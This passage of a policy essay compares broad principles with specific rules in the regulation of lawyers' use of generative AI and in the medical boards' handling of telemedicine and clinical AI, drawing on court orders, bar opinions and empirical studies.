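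The old American treatment of crypto resulted from a broad principle combined with a rigid rule. The definition of an intangible asset was broad enough to cover crypto, but companies that used it then had to follow a strict rule about write-downs. Crypto would have had no standard at all under a narrower definition, and companies might have chosen whichever method made their results look best. If the measurement rule had been more flexible, accountants might have reported market values years earlier, as American broker-dealers did by relying on a general sentence in an industry guide.

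## What did bar associations and courts achieve with guidance on generative AI?

American lawyers have long had a duty to keep their clients' information confidential. Email raised the same kind of problem as stablecoins did for accountants, because the existing rule applied but didn't settle what to do. In 1999 the American Bar Association (ABA) advised in Formal Opinion 99-413 that lawyers could generally send client information by unencrypted email, because email carried a "reasonable expectation of privacy", much as post and landline calls did. In 2017 the ABA qualified this advice in Opinion 477R. Lawyers now had to make reasonable efforts to keep outsiders from reading their messages, and a very sensitive message might need encryption. They had to judge what was reasonable by weighing factors such as the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of a leak and the cost of extra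 protection.

In 2012, between the two opinions, the ABA added a comment to its model rule on competence, telling lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". It also added a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks to its model confidentiality rule. The basic duty of confidentiality stayed the same, but its requirements for lawyers sending email changed.

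The principle therefore needed no rewriting when email became riskier, but the ABA left its 1999 interpretation in place for 18 years. The older opinion was also easier to follow because it worked much like a safe harbour, whereas the 2017 opinion, like Montana's speed law, lists factors without weights. Neither opinion included data on how lawyers protected their email, so the episode is evidence of how long guidance can lag behind technology, but not of whether lawyers followed it.

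### From Mata v. Avianca to Florida's statewide rule

Generative AI gave lawyers much less time to adjust. In 2023 two New York lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, filed a brief in an injury claim against the airline Avianca that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024) recounts that Schwartz had assumed ChatGPT "was like a super search engine". When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two men stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

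Lawyers were already responsible for what they filed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. This is a principle, since it doesn't say what a reasonable inquiry involves. Gunder argues that Rule 11 is a poor tool against lawyers who carelessly rely on AI, and that its weakness probably encouraged judges to write their own orders. Critics had complained for decades that a lawyer could avoid some of its penalties just by withdrawing a bad filing.

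The judges moved fast. The New York Times reported the affair on 27 May 2023, and Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued an order three days later. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces his order and three more that other judges had issued by 8 June, two weeks before the fine in New York. One of the four judges, Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, was more worried about AI programs leaking confidential business information than about invented cases.

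Judges wrote new rules faster than bar associations explained how their existing principles applied, because a single judge can issue an order without a committee or a comment period. The Florida Bar issued Opinion 24-1 in January 2024, about eight months after the news broke, and the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 that July.

Whole courts were slower than single judges. After public comment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas adopted a disclosure rule that took effect 15 months after Starr's order (*Special Order No. 2-98*, 2024). The neighbouring Eastern District chose to warn in 2023 that AI tools make mistakes and that filers must check the output. Its *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025) clarified that the warning covered every litigant and everything an AI tool had generated.

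Florida's courts first issued a mixture of local orders requiring disclosure and certification. *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Florida Supreme Court, 2026) replaced them all with one sentence about legal authorities, which took effect on 15 June. The court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork", and it barred lower courts from imposing such requirements again.

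| Guidance | Operative words | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | An "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" | Principle, because the degree depends on the tool and the task |
| Florida Bar Opinion 24-1 | Lawyers may use AI but must protect confidentiality and do accurate, competent work (paraphrased) | Principle, with some more specific advice on matters such as data policies |
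| Judge Starr's order | "checked for accuracy, using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a human being" | Rule that fixes the method |
| Judge Baylson's order (Pennsylvania) | Disclose that AI "has been used in any way" and certify that each citation "has been verified as accurate" | Rule that requires disclosure and checking |
| Northern District of Texas | A brief prepared using AI "must disclose this fact on the first page" | Rule that requires only disclosure |
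| Eastern District of Texas | Filers "must review and verify" what AI generates | In between, because it names the task but not how thorough to be |
| Florida Supreme Court | Authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Rule that fixes the result and leaves the method open |

### How the rules fitted the technology

Most courts that address AI have issued warnings rather than rules. A tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists 479 entries that suggest caution, 190 that require disclosure or verification, and five that prohibit AI. Some of the rules suited the technology poorly from the start, and others became less suitable as AI spread into ordinary software.

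Orders that cover any use of AI are over-inclusive. Baylson's is one example, and another is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025), which requires filers to disclose AI used "in any capacity". Grossman and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a lawyer who corrected a brief with Grammarly would have to report it. They also correctly predicted that search engines and word processors would soon contain language models. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. If nearly every brief carries a disclosure, a judge can't use disclosures to decide which briefs to check.

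Other rules miss conduct they were presumably meant to cover. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that a federal judge decided in December 2024 that the Northern District of Texas rule applied to briefs but not to complaints. A man representing himself therefore couldn't have broken it, even if AI had written his amended complaint. In Illinois, Judge Sharon Coleman prohibits using AI to "draft memoranda". National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) points out that a lawyer could still do the research with AI, write the memorandum without it and include fake cases the AI invented.

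The exceptions in some bans have also grown. Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed court orders in April 2026, describes a ban from the Southern District of Ohio. It forbids using any AI to prepare a filing, but exempts information from legal or internet search engines and Microsoft's office programs. All of these now include generative AI, so the ban may allow much of the AI use it was meant to prevent.

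Starr's order has a similar problem. It tells people to check AI's work in "traditional legal databases", but the companies that run those databases now sell AI research tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a test in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17 to 33 percent of queries. It also mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The Denton County District Courts in Texas avoid this problem by requiring a human to check AI's work against "traditional (non-AI) legal sources".

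Prescribing the method in this way also rules out AI checkers, however good they become. Starr allowed for that by letting any party argue that a particular platform was accurate enough to use. This keeps a rule up to date with little work for the rule-maker, because the people who want the change have to produce the evidence for it.

Florida's wording is less likely to become outdated because it doesn't mention AI. As with the 1985 software standard, compliance depends on the result. A lawyer can use a law library, a database or an AI checker, provided the authorities are real and accurately cited.

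The new duty is also stricter than the one beside it. Florida's signers need only believe "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for a document, but the sentence about authorities has no such qualification, so an honest typing error would make it untrue. This could plausibly happen, since Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than ten human citation errors in appellate briefs from before ChatGPT existed. Judges can still decline to impose a sanction, and Florida relies on that discretion to separate typing errors from invented authorities.

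The state's ban on local disclosure requirements is binding. The Illinois Supreme Court instead issued nonbinding guidance that judges should not require lawyers to disclose AI use. Several Illinois judges require it anyway, according to National Law Review.

### What a disclosure rule added in practice

A specific rule and a general principle worked together in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), a case from October 2025. The plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions, then put 11 statements from its output into his client's sworn declaration as quotations. None of the quotations existed. He hadn't disclosed his use of AI, and under the Northern District of Texas rule a brief without a disclosure counts as certifying that no AI was used. The judge therefore didn't need to ask how careful the lawyer had been to establish that he had certified something false.

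But the penalty rested on Rule 11, which the lawyer would have broken even without the disclosure rule. The judge ordered him to pay the costs of the other side's reply and take two hours of classes on AI because the false quotations had no evidence behind them. The other side's lawyers found the problem when they looked for the quotations and couldn't find them, not through the missing disclosure.

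This is probably typical of disclosure rules. If a filing contains no visible errors, a court has little chance of proving that AI helped to write it. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one AI detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings. Disclosure can also hurt honest filers, since Yeary advises lawyers to read their opponents' certificates for grounds to challenge them. We therefore don't know how many lawyers comply with disclosure rules, and courts mostly catch violators who also made mistakes.

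The National Law Review mainly objects that signing another certificate won't deter a lawyer who recklessly ignores Rule 11. This seems right for reckless lawyers, but Schwartz's excuse was that he "could not fathom" ChatGPT inventing cases. A specific order would have removed that excuse, and specific rules seemed to work the same way in the experiments on ethical decisions. The benefit should shrink as the danger becomes common knowledge, and the judge in *Wilson* already described the pitfalls of AI as "well-established".

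### Whether invented citations have declined

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, counts decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. By late November 2026 he had counted 2,334. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that his count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

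Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He also doubts that the problem was ever very big, and he has found few cases compared with the number courts handle. According to *Pro Se Automation*, federal courts alone handled roughly 4.6 million non-prisoner civil cases between fiscal years 2005 and 2026, or more than 200,000 a year. However, his database leaves out every invented citation that no judge noticed or wrote about.

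The decline may be partly due to a lag in the data, because he often finds decisions some time after courts issue them. His November figures imply that courts had issued about 1,630 such decisions by mid-May, if those in the second quarter were evenly spread. But the 17 May copy of the database listed only 1,455, with about 175 missing. If a similar number are missing now and half of them belong to the third quarter, its total will eventually rise to about 464, and the decline will disappear. In April, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quoted Charlotin as saying that the rate was still increasing.

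Liu and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that models have steadily improved. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fake or had the wrong case name fell from around 25 percent in early versions to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. But the study doesn't cover the 2026 models, so Charlotin could still be right about this year.

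### Why the counts can't show which guidance worked

Even if the decline is real, we can't tell from it whether lawyers responded to principles, rules, fines or better software. Florida's statewide rule can't explain much of it, because the rule took effect two weeks before the end of the second quarter and the database dates each case by the court's decision, which may come months after the filing.

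The counts are especially hard to interpret because AI use is growing. Stanford HAI found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and one in 100 contains an invented case, for a total of 1,000 bad filings. If they file 300,000 the next year and one in 200 does, there will be 1,500. The count will have risen by half even though the error rate halved. National Law Review concludes from rising numbers that disclosure requirements "are not working", but the numbers might have risen faster without the requirements.

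Bar associations also have no authority over many of the people in the database. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. An ethics opinion doesn't bind people who aren't lawyers, although court orders and Florida's new rule do. The share of non-prisoner federal civil cases filed without a lawyer rose from its usual level of about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*. This could increase the number of fake citations even if every lawyer followed the guidance.

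Detection has been changing too. Judges who have written an order about AI may look harder for invented cases and find more of them, which would make the order seem to have failed. Once fake citations become routine, judges may stop writing about each one, and the count would fall even if lawyers filed just as many. Penalties have also grown, from $5,000 in the Avianca case to $109,700 in sanctions and costs for one Oregon lawyer in 2026. Liu and colleagues report that judges imposed heavier penalties because lighter ones hadn't deterred people.

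No study seems to have compared error rates in courts with and without AI orders. The closest thing to a before-and-after record comes from the Eastern District of Texas, which issued a warning in 2023 and widened it in 2025. When it widened the warning, the court wrote that it had seen "an increasing number" of improper AI filings despite the first one. This suggests that the first warning didn't solve the problem, but the court gave no figures and AI use was growing everywhere.

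Texas would be a good place for a proper comparison of disclosure requirements and warnings, because its federal districts are under the same appeals court. The Northern District has required disclosure since September 2024. The Eastern District has relied on a warning, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in General Order 2025-04 (2025), also cautions people not to file AI drafts without checking them. However, some judges in these districts, including Starr, have their own requirements, which would complicate the comparison.

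Researchers could use those differences between judges to estimate the effect of the orders. Federal courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could compare filings within one district between judges who have an AI order and judges who don't. They would have to check a sample of citations themselves, so that the result didn't depend on which judges noticed errors. The comparison might still understate the effect, because a lawyer who learns to check citations for one judge will probably do it for the others.

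### Subtler errors

An invented case is the easiest kind of AI error to prove. In October 2026, Demir counted 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database, about 42 percent, in which someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Many of these filings also contained invented cases. Hicks adds that in recent tests even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

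It's less clear that these errors are replacing invented cases, since nobody has published consistent yearly figures for their share. Such errors were there from the beginning. Charlotin's entry for the Avianca case lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. If courts and software now catch most invented cases, misrepresented ones will make up a larger share of the remaining errors even if lawyers file no more of them than before.

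At least one reported case is closer to gaming. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place, so the brief was just as misleading.

How well a rule deals with these errors depends on a few words. Florida's requirement that authorities be "accurately cited" might cover only names, dates and page numbers, or it might also cover what a case decided. Courts will have to settle this, so part of the rule is still a principle. According to Demir, Texas has proposed that signers vouch only that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer who exaggerates what a real case decided could argue that this isn't fabrication. The *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* from Starr's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern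 District of Texas, is more explicit, and its list of what a human must check includes "paraphrased assertions, and legal analysis".

Software can't yet do all of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5 with search tools found 84 percent of the errors overall but only 53 percent of the wrong page references, and about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Demir asked models which of several holdings a court had cited a case for. When he removed the right answer, the six ordinary language models he tested still picked a wrong one in 38 to 86 percent of cases, though they could have answered "none of these". A lawyer who relies on such a model to confirm a citation may therefore get a confident answer when no holding fits.

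National Law Review proposes a narrower solution, in which lawyers file a copy of every case they cite and the court's software rejects any filing with a copy missing. It argues that nobody can produce a copy of a case that doesn't exist, but Schwartz and LoDuca did, because ChatGPT wrote the opinions for them. The court's software would therefore have to look up each case in an independent database, but Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 correct citations that the largest free database couldn't match. Automatic rejection would have blocked all of them, and people who can't afford a commercial database would have the most trouble proving that their cases were real.

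### AI agents that act for lawyers

Verification duties rely on a person being able to check an AI's draft before it has any effect. An AI agent can send an email or accept a meeting itself, so it may already have caused harm by the time a lawyer checks its work. Bar associations began to deal with this in late 2026.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, contains 20 guidelines, including one on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The association grouped it with the guidelines on supervising junior lawyers, nonlawyers and outside vendors, which treats agents as a new case of an existing duty to supervise. The guidelines take up about 11 pages, and the commentary on applying them is several times longer. The document recommends periodic updates, so the association evidently doesn't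 expect the present wording to last.

The Florida Bar's proposed advisory opinion is more specific. Under it, AI agents should never take depositions (formal interviews of witnesses under oath), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). Lawyers would also have to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording their conversations. The bar gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar and directs other agents to read the lawyer's email and transcribe meetings, with each agent posing its own risks.

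The first two prohibitions are rules. The third is a principle, which probably covers far more of a lawyer's work and may also be needed to interpret the other two. An agent that questions a witness by itself is clearly taking a deposition. It's harder to say whether an agent is negotiating when it makes and accepts offers within a range the lawyer has approved. The lawyer used judgment in setting the range, but the agent decides how much to concede within it.

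A bar committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring. Even then, the opinion would be advisory. In the same year, Florida's highest court had replaced the AI-specific part of its filing requirements with a duty that applies to any technology, while the state's bar was drafting a list of things that one kind of AI must never do. The two approaches are compatible because they address different risks. A court can check a finished brief without knowing how the lawyer wrote it, but a client may not be able to undo a deal if an agent has settled the claim for too little.

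## What happened when medical boards regulated telemedicine and AI?

Medical boards had to regulate telemedicine, the treatment of patients by phone, video or message, long before generative AI reached the courts. The Texas Medical Board insisted on a specific rule that doctors must examine patients in person before prescribing, and fought over it in court for six years. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advised boards to hold remote doctors to the ordinary standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would do for the same patient.

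### The Texas rule and Teladoc

Teladoc sells phone consultations, typically to employers who pay a subscription for their workers. A doctor reads the patient's records, calls the patient and can prescribe some medicines, but not controlled drugs such as opioids. Texas accounted for about 23 percent of the company's 2014 revenue, according to Midpage's case summary, *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board*.

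In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas traced the dispute to a 2003 rule. The rule required doctors, before prescribing, to reach a diagnosis through "acceptable medical practices such as" taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests. Because "such as" introduced these as examples, the rule left doctors some room for judgment.

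In October 2010 the board limited its definition of telemedicine to technology that let the doctor "see and hear the patient in real time". It also made clear that telemedicine doctors had to conduct a physical examination. Teladoc responded by dropping video calls in Texas, presumably hoping that phone calls alone would fall outside the definition. If so, a rule that favoured doctors seeing their patients had the opposite effect at Teladoc.

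In a June 2011 letter, the board told Teladoc that the 2003 rule required a "face-to-face" examination. Teladoc sued, and a state court temporarily stopped the board from enforcing this reading. In December 2014 an appeals court found that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including". This change turned the rule's examples into requirements, and the board had made it without following the procedure for amending a rule.

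The board issued an emergency rule the next month requiring an in-person evaluation, and a state court blocked that too. In April 2015 the board went through the formal procedure and voted for a permanent version. Teladoc sued in federal court 19 days later.

### A board run by competitors

Teladoc's federal lawsuit relied partly on antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to shut out a rival. Most of the Texas board's members were doctors, and Teladoc alleged that Texas doctors' complaints about competition had prompted the 2011 letter.

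States can normally restrict competition without breaking antitrust law. But earlier in 2015 the US Supreme Court had ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled. A board controlled by members of the profession it regulates shares this immunity only if the state has a clear policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. Troutman's *Texas Medical Board Loses Bid for State Action Immunity* explains that having the power to supervise the board isn't enough. In December 2015 the federal judge refused to grant the Texas board immunity or dismiss the case.

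The board appealed. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Texas Medical Association supported it, according to The Hospitalist, but it had few other allies and later dropped the appeal. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice both backed Teladoc in September 2016, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy (2017).

The board's members may have sincerely believed that their rule protected patients. A doctor who has always examined people in person can easily conclude that remote care is unsafe, especially when that conclusion is good for business. Self-serving bias can affect the people who write norms as well as those who follow them. Principles don't remove this problem, because a board of competitors could still apply a vague standard of care more harshly to remote doctors.

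The Texas legislature settled the matter with a law that the governor signed on 27 May 2017 (Norton Rose Fulbright, *The Texas legislature expands telemedicine*). The law holds remote doctors to the same standard of care as doctors who see patients in person, and forbids boards to set a higher one for telemedicine (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 1107*, 2017). It leaves several boards to define a "valid prescription" together and publish answers to common questions. The medical board's revised rules took effect in November, and Teladoc dropped its lawsuit the same week (Perlman, *Teladoc Drops Antitrust Suit Against Texas Med Board*, 2017).

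### What the rule protected and what it blocked

Because the case ended early, no court decided whether the rule's safety benefits justified its drawbacks. The rule probably protected some patients with conditions that a doctor can't detect by phone, such as an abdominal lump. But Teladoc argued that it applied regardless of medical need, so it would also have covered a patient with a familiar complaint and complete records. The rule could also fail to prevent bad care, since a doctor could comply by doing a hurried examination.

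Teladoc presented evidence that the board's restrictions would raise prices and reduce access to care, and the judge noted that the board hadn't rebutted that evidence. According to the McDermott Will & Emery article *Last but Not Least, Texas Takes the Final Steps to Embrace Telemedicine*, the first meeting had to take place at an "established medical site", which would have made the rule hardest to meet for people who lived far from one.

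The size of the loss is less clear. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2019), which campaigns for market-based policies, put the average cost of a remote consultation at $79 or less and of an office visit at $146. It also cited a RAND study in which 88 percent of telemedicine visits for acute respiratory illness did not replace other care. The foundation concluded that these patients would otherwise have had no care.

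On these figures, 100 remote visits cost $7,900 and replace 12 office visits that would have cost about $1,750, so total spending rises by more than $6,000. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how many of the other 88 patients needed a doctor, since many respiratory illnesses are colds that clear up without treatment.

### The Federation's standard of care

Unlike Texas, FSMB's *Model Policy for the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies* (2014) allowed doctors to take on a new patient without meeting in person, "provided the standard of care is met". This principle is less vague than it looks, because doctors already know what they would do for the same patient in the office.

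Two of the policy's more specific parts caused difficulties. It defined telemedicine as "generally" not a phone call, email or instant message, which put services like Teladoc's in doubt. Lathrop GPM's *Telemedicine Standards Approved by the Leading Organization of State Medical Boards* reports that insurers, providers and patient advocates warned that this could cut off people who relied on phones or messages. The policy also ruled out prescribing "based solely on an online questionnaire". This rule made sense for fixed forms, but later questionnaires could adapt to a patient's answers.

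FSMB revised the policy after remote visits rose by more than 2,000 percent in the first six months of the pandemic. *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022) keeps the standard of care and says explicitly that doctors don't need to meet patients in person first. It narrows the questionnaire ban to "static" forms and those that don't collect enough information, and requires doctors who use adaptive questionnaires to be able to ask follow-up questions. If the standard of care would require a physical examination in the office, a remote doctor must use images, live video or another method as needed to make the diagnosis.

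The central principle therefore lasted through eight years of rapid change, but the questionnaire rule needed an update. State boards then had to decide whether to adopt the new text. The Vermont Board of Medical Practice adopted its first policy in May 2015, 13 months after FSMB's, and updated it in 2023, according to its *Policy on the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies* (2023).

### Whether stricter rules reduced access

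During the pandemic, five Midwestern states let doctors from other states treat their residents remotely. Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Wisconsin also waived the requirement that doctor and patient already have a relationship, but Illinois did not. *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) used this difference to estimate what the relationship requirement had been blocking.

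They used insurance claims for about 2 million patients in three metropolitan areas that cross state borders to compare the change in the four states with the change in Illinois. Anything that affected both sides of a border equally, such as fear of infection, should cancel out.

The waiver was associated with a rise of 5.75 percentage points in the share of out-of-state mental health visits that took place remotely. Koumpias and colleagues also report this as a 467 percent increase, which is so large because the average share in those states had been only 1.2 percent. Out-of-state remote visits did not rise significantly as a share of all mental health visits.

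The waiver had no significant effect on new patients, the people it was meant to help. The increase came from established patients, who should already have met the requirement. Perhaps their doctors worried less about audits once the requirement was gone, or perhaps something else changed differently in Illinois. Because the study compares only five states, its significance tests are also less reliable than its sample of 2 million patients would suggest.

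The sample also left out many of the people who stood to gain most, because everyone in it had already had an in-person mental health visit in 2019. "New" patients were new only to their doctor, so the study can't show whether the waiver helped people who had been getting no mental health care.

*Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries During the COVID-19 Pandemic* studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. It found that in early 2021 patients had already seen the same clinician in person before 75.8 percent of remote visits within their state and 62.8 percent of out-of-state ones. A rule requiring a prior in-person visit would thus have affected up to about a quarter of the in-state visits and 37 percent of the out-of-state visits. Some of those patients would have made the extra trip, so fewer would have lost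 care.

Both studies counted visits, so neither can show whether strict rules prevented bad diagnoses. *Telemedicine interventions for improving antibiotic stewardship and prescribing* reviewed four studies that compared remote and in-person consultations. Remote doctors prescribed antibiotics more often in one study (52 percent against 42) and less often in the other three. These studies can't show the effect of strict rules either, because they didn't compare states with strict and permissive rules.

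Practice rules may also matter less than payment. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?* reviews laws that make insurers pay the same for remote and in-person care. It reports that community health centres conducted 42 percent of visits remotely in states with such laws and 29 percent in other states. If insurers won't pay for remote visits, removing the in-person requirement may achieve little.

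### A registration that took 18 years

Controlled drugs such as opioids and stimulants are a harder case, because some online prescribers have supplied people who were misusing them. Ryan Haight was 18 when he died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed a law in his name that generally requires doctors to evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet.

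The in-person rule is easy to enforce because an investigator only has to establish whether the doctor and patient ever met, but it is a crude test of good care. DEA and HHS's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) explains that the requirement no longer applies after one visit, however long ago it was and whatever it was for. A doctor who once treated someone's sprained ankle could prescribe them a stimulant remotely ten years later without seeing them again, as long as the prescription had a legitimate medical purpose.

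Congress expected the rule to be too strict for some patients, so it included seven exceptions. One was a "special registration", which would let approved doctors prescribe without a prior visit. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had to write the details. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Special Registration for Telemedicine*, the 2008 law set no deadline. DEA promised a rule in 2009 but hadn't produced one by October 2018, when Congress gave it a year. DEA missed that deadline, according to the National Council's *DEA Misses Deadline for Teleprescribing Special Registration*.

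A different exception, for public health emergencies, worked within weeks. The government declared the COVID-19 emergency at the end of January 2020, and by the end of March DEA had issued two letters allowing doctors to prescribe controlled drugs remotely without a prior visit. When the emergency was about to end, DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services extended this permission, and they went on to do so four times:

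| Extension | Issued | Lasted until |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 2023 | 11 November 2023, or a year longer for relationships formed by then |
| Second | October 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
| Third | November 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Fourth | December 2025 | 31 December 2026 |

By then many patients depended on the exemption. The fourth extension cites unpublished data on 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions that 258 organisations issued in 2024. About 16 percent, or more than 7 million, went to patients who had not first been evaluated in person. Returning to the original rule could have blocked prescriptions like these.

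DEA published *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) on 2 December 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 years after Congress authorised the special registration and seven years after the missed deadline. Even then, one temporary authority to prescribe continues until August 2027, and doctors don't have to comply with one of the reporting requirements until 2032.

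Qualified doctors can register to prescribe drugs in schedules III to V, the less tightly controlled groups. Psychiatrists, hospice doctors and some other specialists can also register for schedule II, which includes the strongest opioids in ordinary medical use. The DEA had proposed that doctors check every state's prescription database for signs of misuse, but dropped this as impractical after reading 6,475 comments. Doctors must instead check the databases of a few defined groups of states, plus any state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. The last requirement is a principle that covers cases the list might miss.

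The DEA says the new system will end the reliance on "recurring temporary extensions" (DEA, 2026). The AMA welcomed the system in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*, but telehealth lobbyists say some provisions could reduce access, according to *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026).

Congress foresaw the need for flexibility in 2008, but nobody could use one of the exceptions until an agency had written detailed rules for it, which caused the delay. The emergency exception needed only an official declaration and a decision by the DEA, so it could be used when the pandemic began.

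### Medical boards' guidance on AI

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) chose not to write detailed rules for AI. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) argues that regulating specific applications "will prove ineffective" because regulators can't keep pace. It recommends relying instead on established ethical principles and holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and any resulting harm. The report is nonbinding, but JD Supra notes that FSMB represents 71 boards with the power to discipline doctors.

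The guidance is more specific in places. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason, and one who rejects it should document why. Following the AI without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. When nobody can trace how an AI reached its answer, the doctor should still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of it. Doctors should also tell patients when and how they use AI.

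States soon began turning that last recommendation into law. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A Texas law from later that year, Senate Bill 1188, requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis both to tell their patients and to review the records it creates. Because California accepts review in place of disclosure, its law gives a busy clinic a reason to approve messages after a quick glance, much as nursing homes could satisfy inspectors with the right paperwork.

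### When the AI is better than its supervisor

FSMB's guidance is based on its April 2024 assessment that AI tools generally can't replace a doctor's judgment. It is much less useful to a doctor whose AI is right more often than the doctor is.

Suppose the doctor and the AI each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 75 of them, only the AI is right about 15, only the doctor is right about five, and both are wrong about the other five. The patients get 90 correct diagnoses if the doctor always accepts the AI's answer, and 80 if the doctor always insists on their own.

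To get more than 90 cases right, the doctor must overrule the AI in some of the five cases where only the doctor is right, and in fewer of the 15 where only the AI is right. But the doctor may feel equally confident in all 20. Being responsible for the outcome gives them a strong reason to choose well, but not a way to know which diagnosis is right. A lawyer can check an AI's citation by looking up the case, whereas a doctor may not find out which diagnosis was right until the patient recovers or gets worse.

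The duty to give reasons doesn't solve this, because a trained doctor can usually write a plausible justification for either choice. It may also push doctors towards accepting the AI's answer. If a doctor overrules a correct recommendation and the patient is harmed, the disciplinary panel will find that recommendation in the file, and hindsight bias will make the mistake look obvious. A cautious doctor could therefore follow the AI every time and add a standard paragraph of reasons. In this example that would help patients, but the doctor's supervision would contribute nothing.

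Holding the doctor responsible still has some value because it gives patients someone to complain about, and gives doctors a reason to avoid unreliable tools and to check for facts the AI didn't have, such as an allergy missing from the records. For the harder decisions, doctors need evidence about when overruling the AI helps. FSMB recommends that hospitals give doctors performance reports on their AI tools and review them regularly. If those reports also included what happened after doctors overruled the AI, a hospital could identify the kinds of case in which its doctors should trust their own judgment, and ask for a second opinion in the others.

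The principle is even less useful when no doctor makes the decision. FSMB noted that medical boards regulate doctors, not the tools they use, and advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic could renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the AI could then handle that class alone.

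This is a bright-line threshold, and it is better at detecting common errors than rare ones. If one renewal in 20 were wrong, the reviewers would almost certainly see several errors. If one in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, the first 250 would have a 78 percent chance of containing no such error.

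## What happened when engineering codes moved from prescriptions to performance goals?

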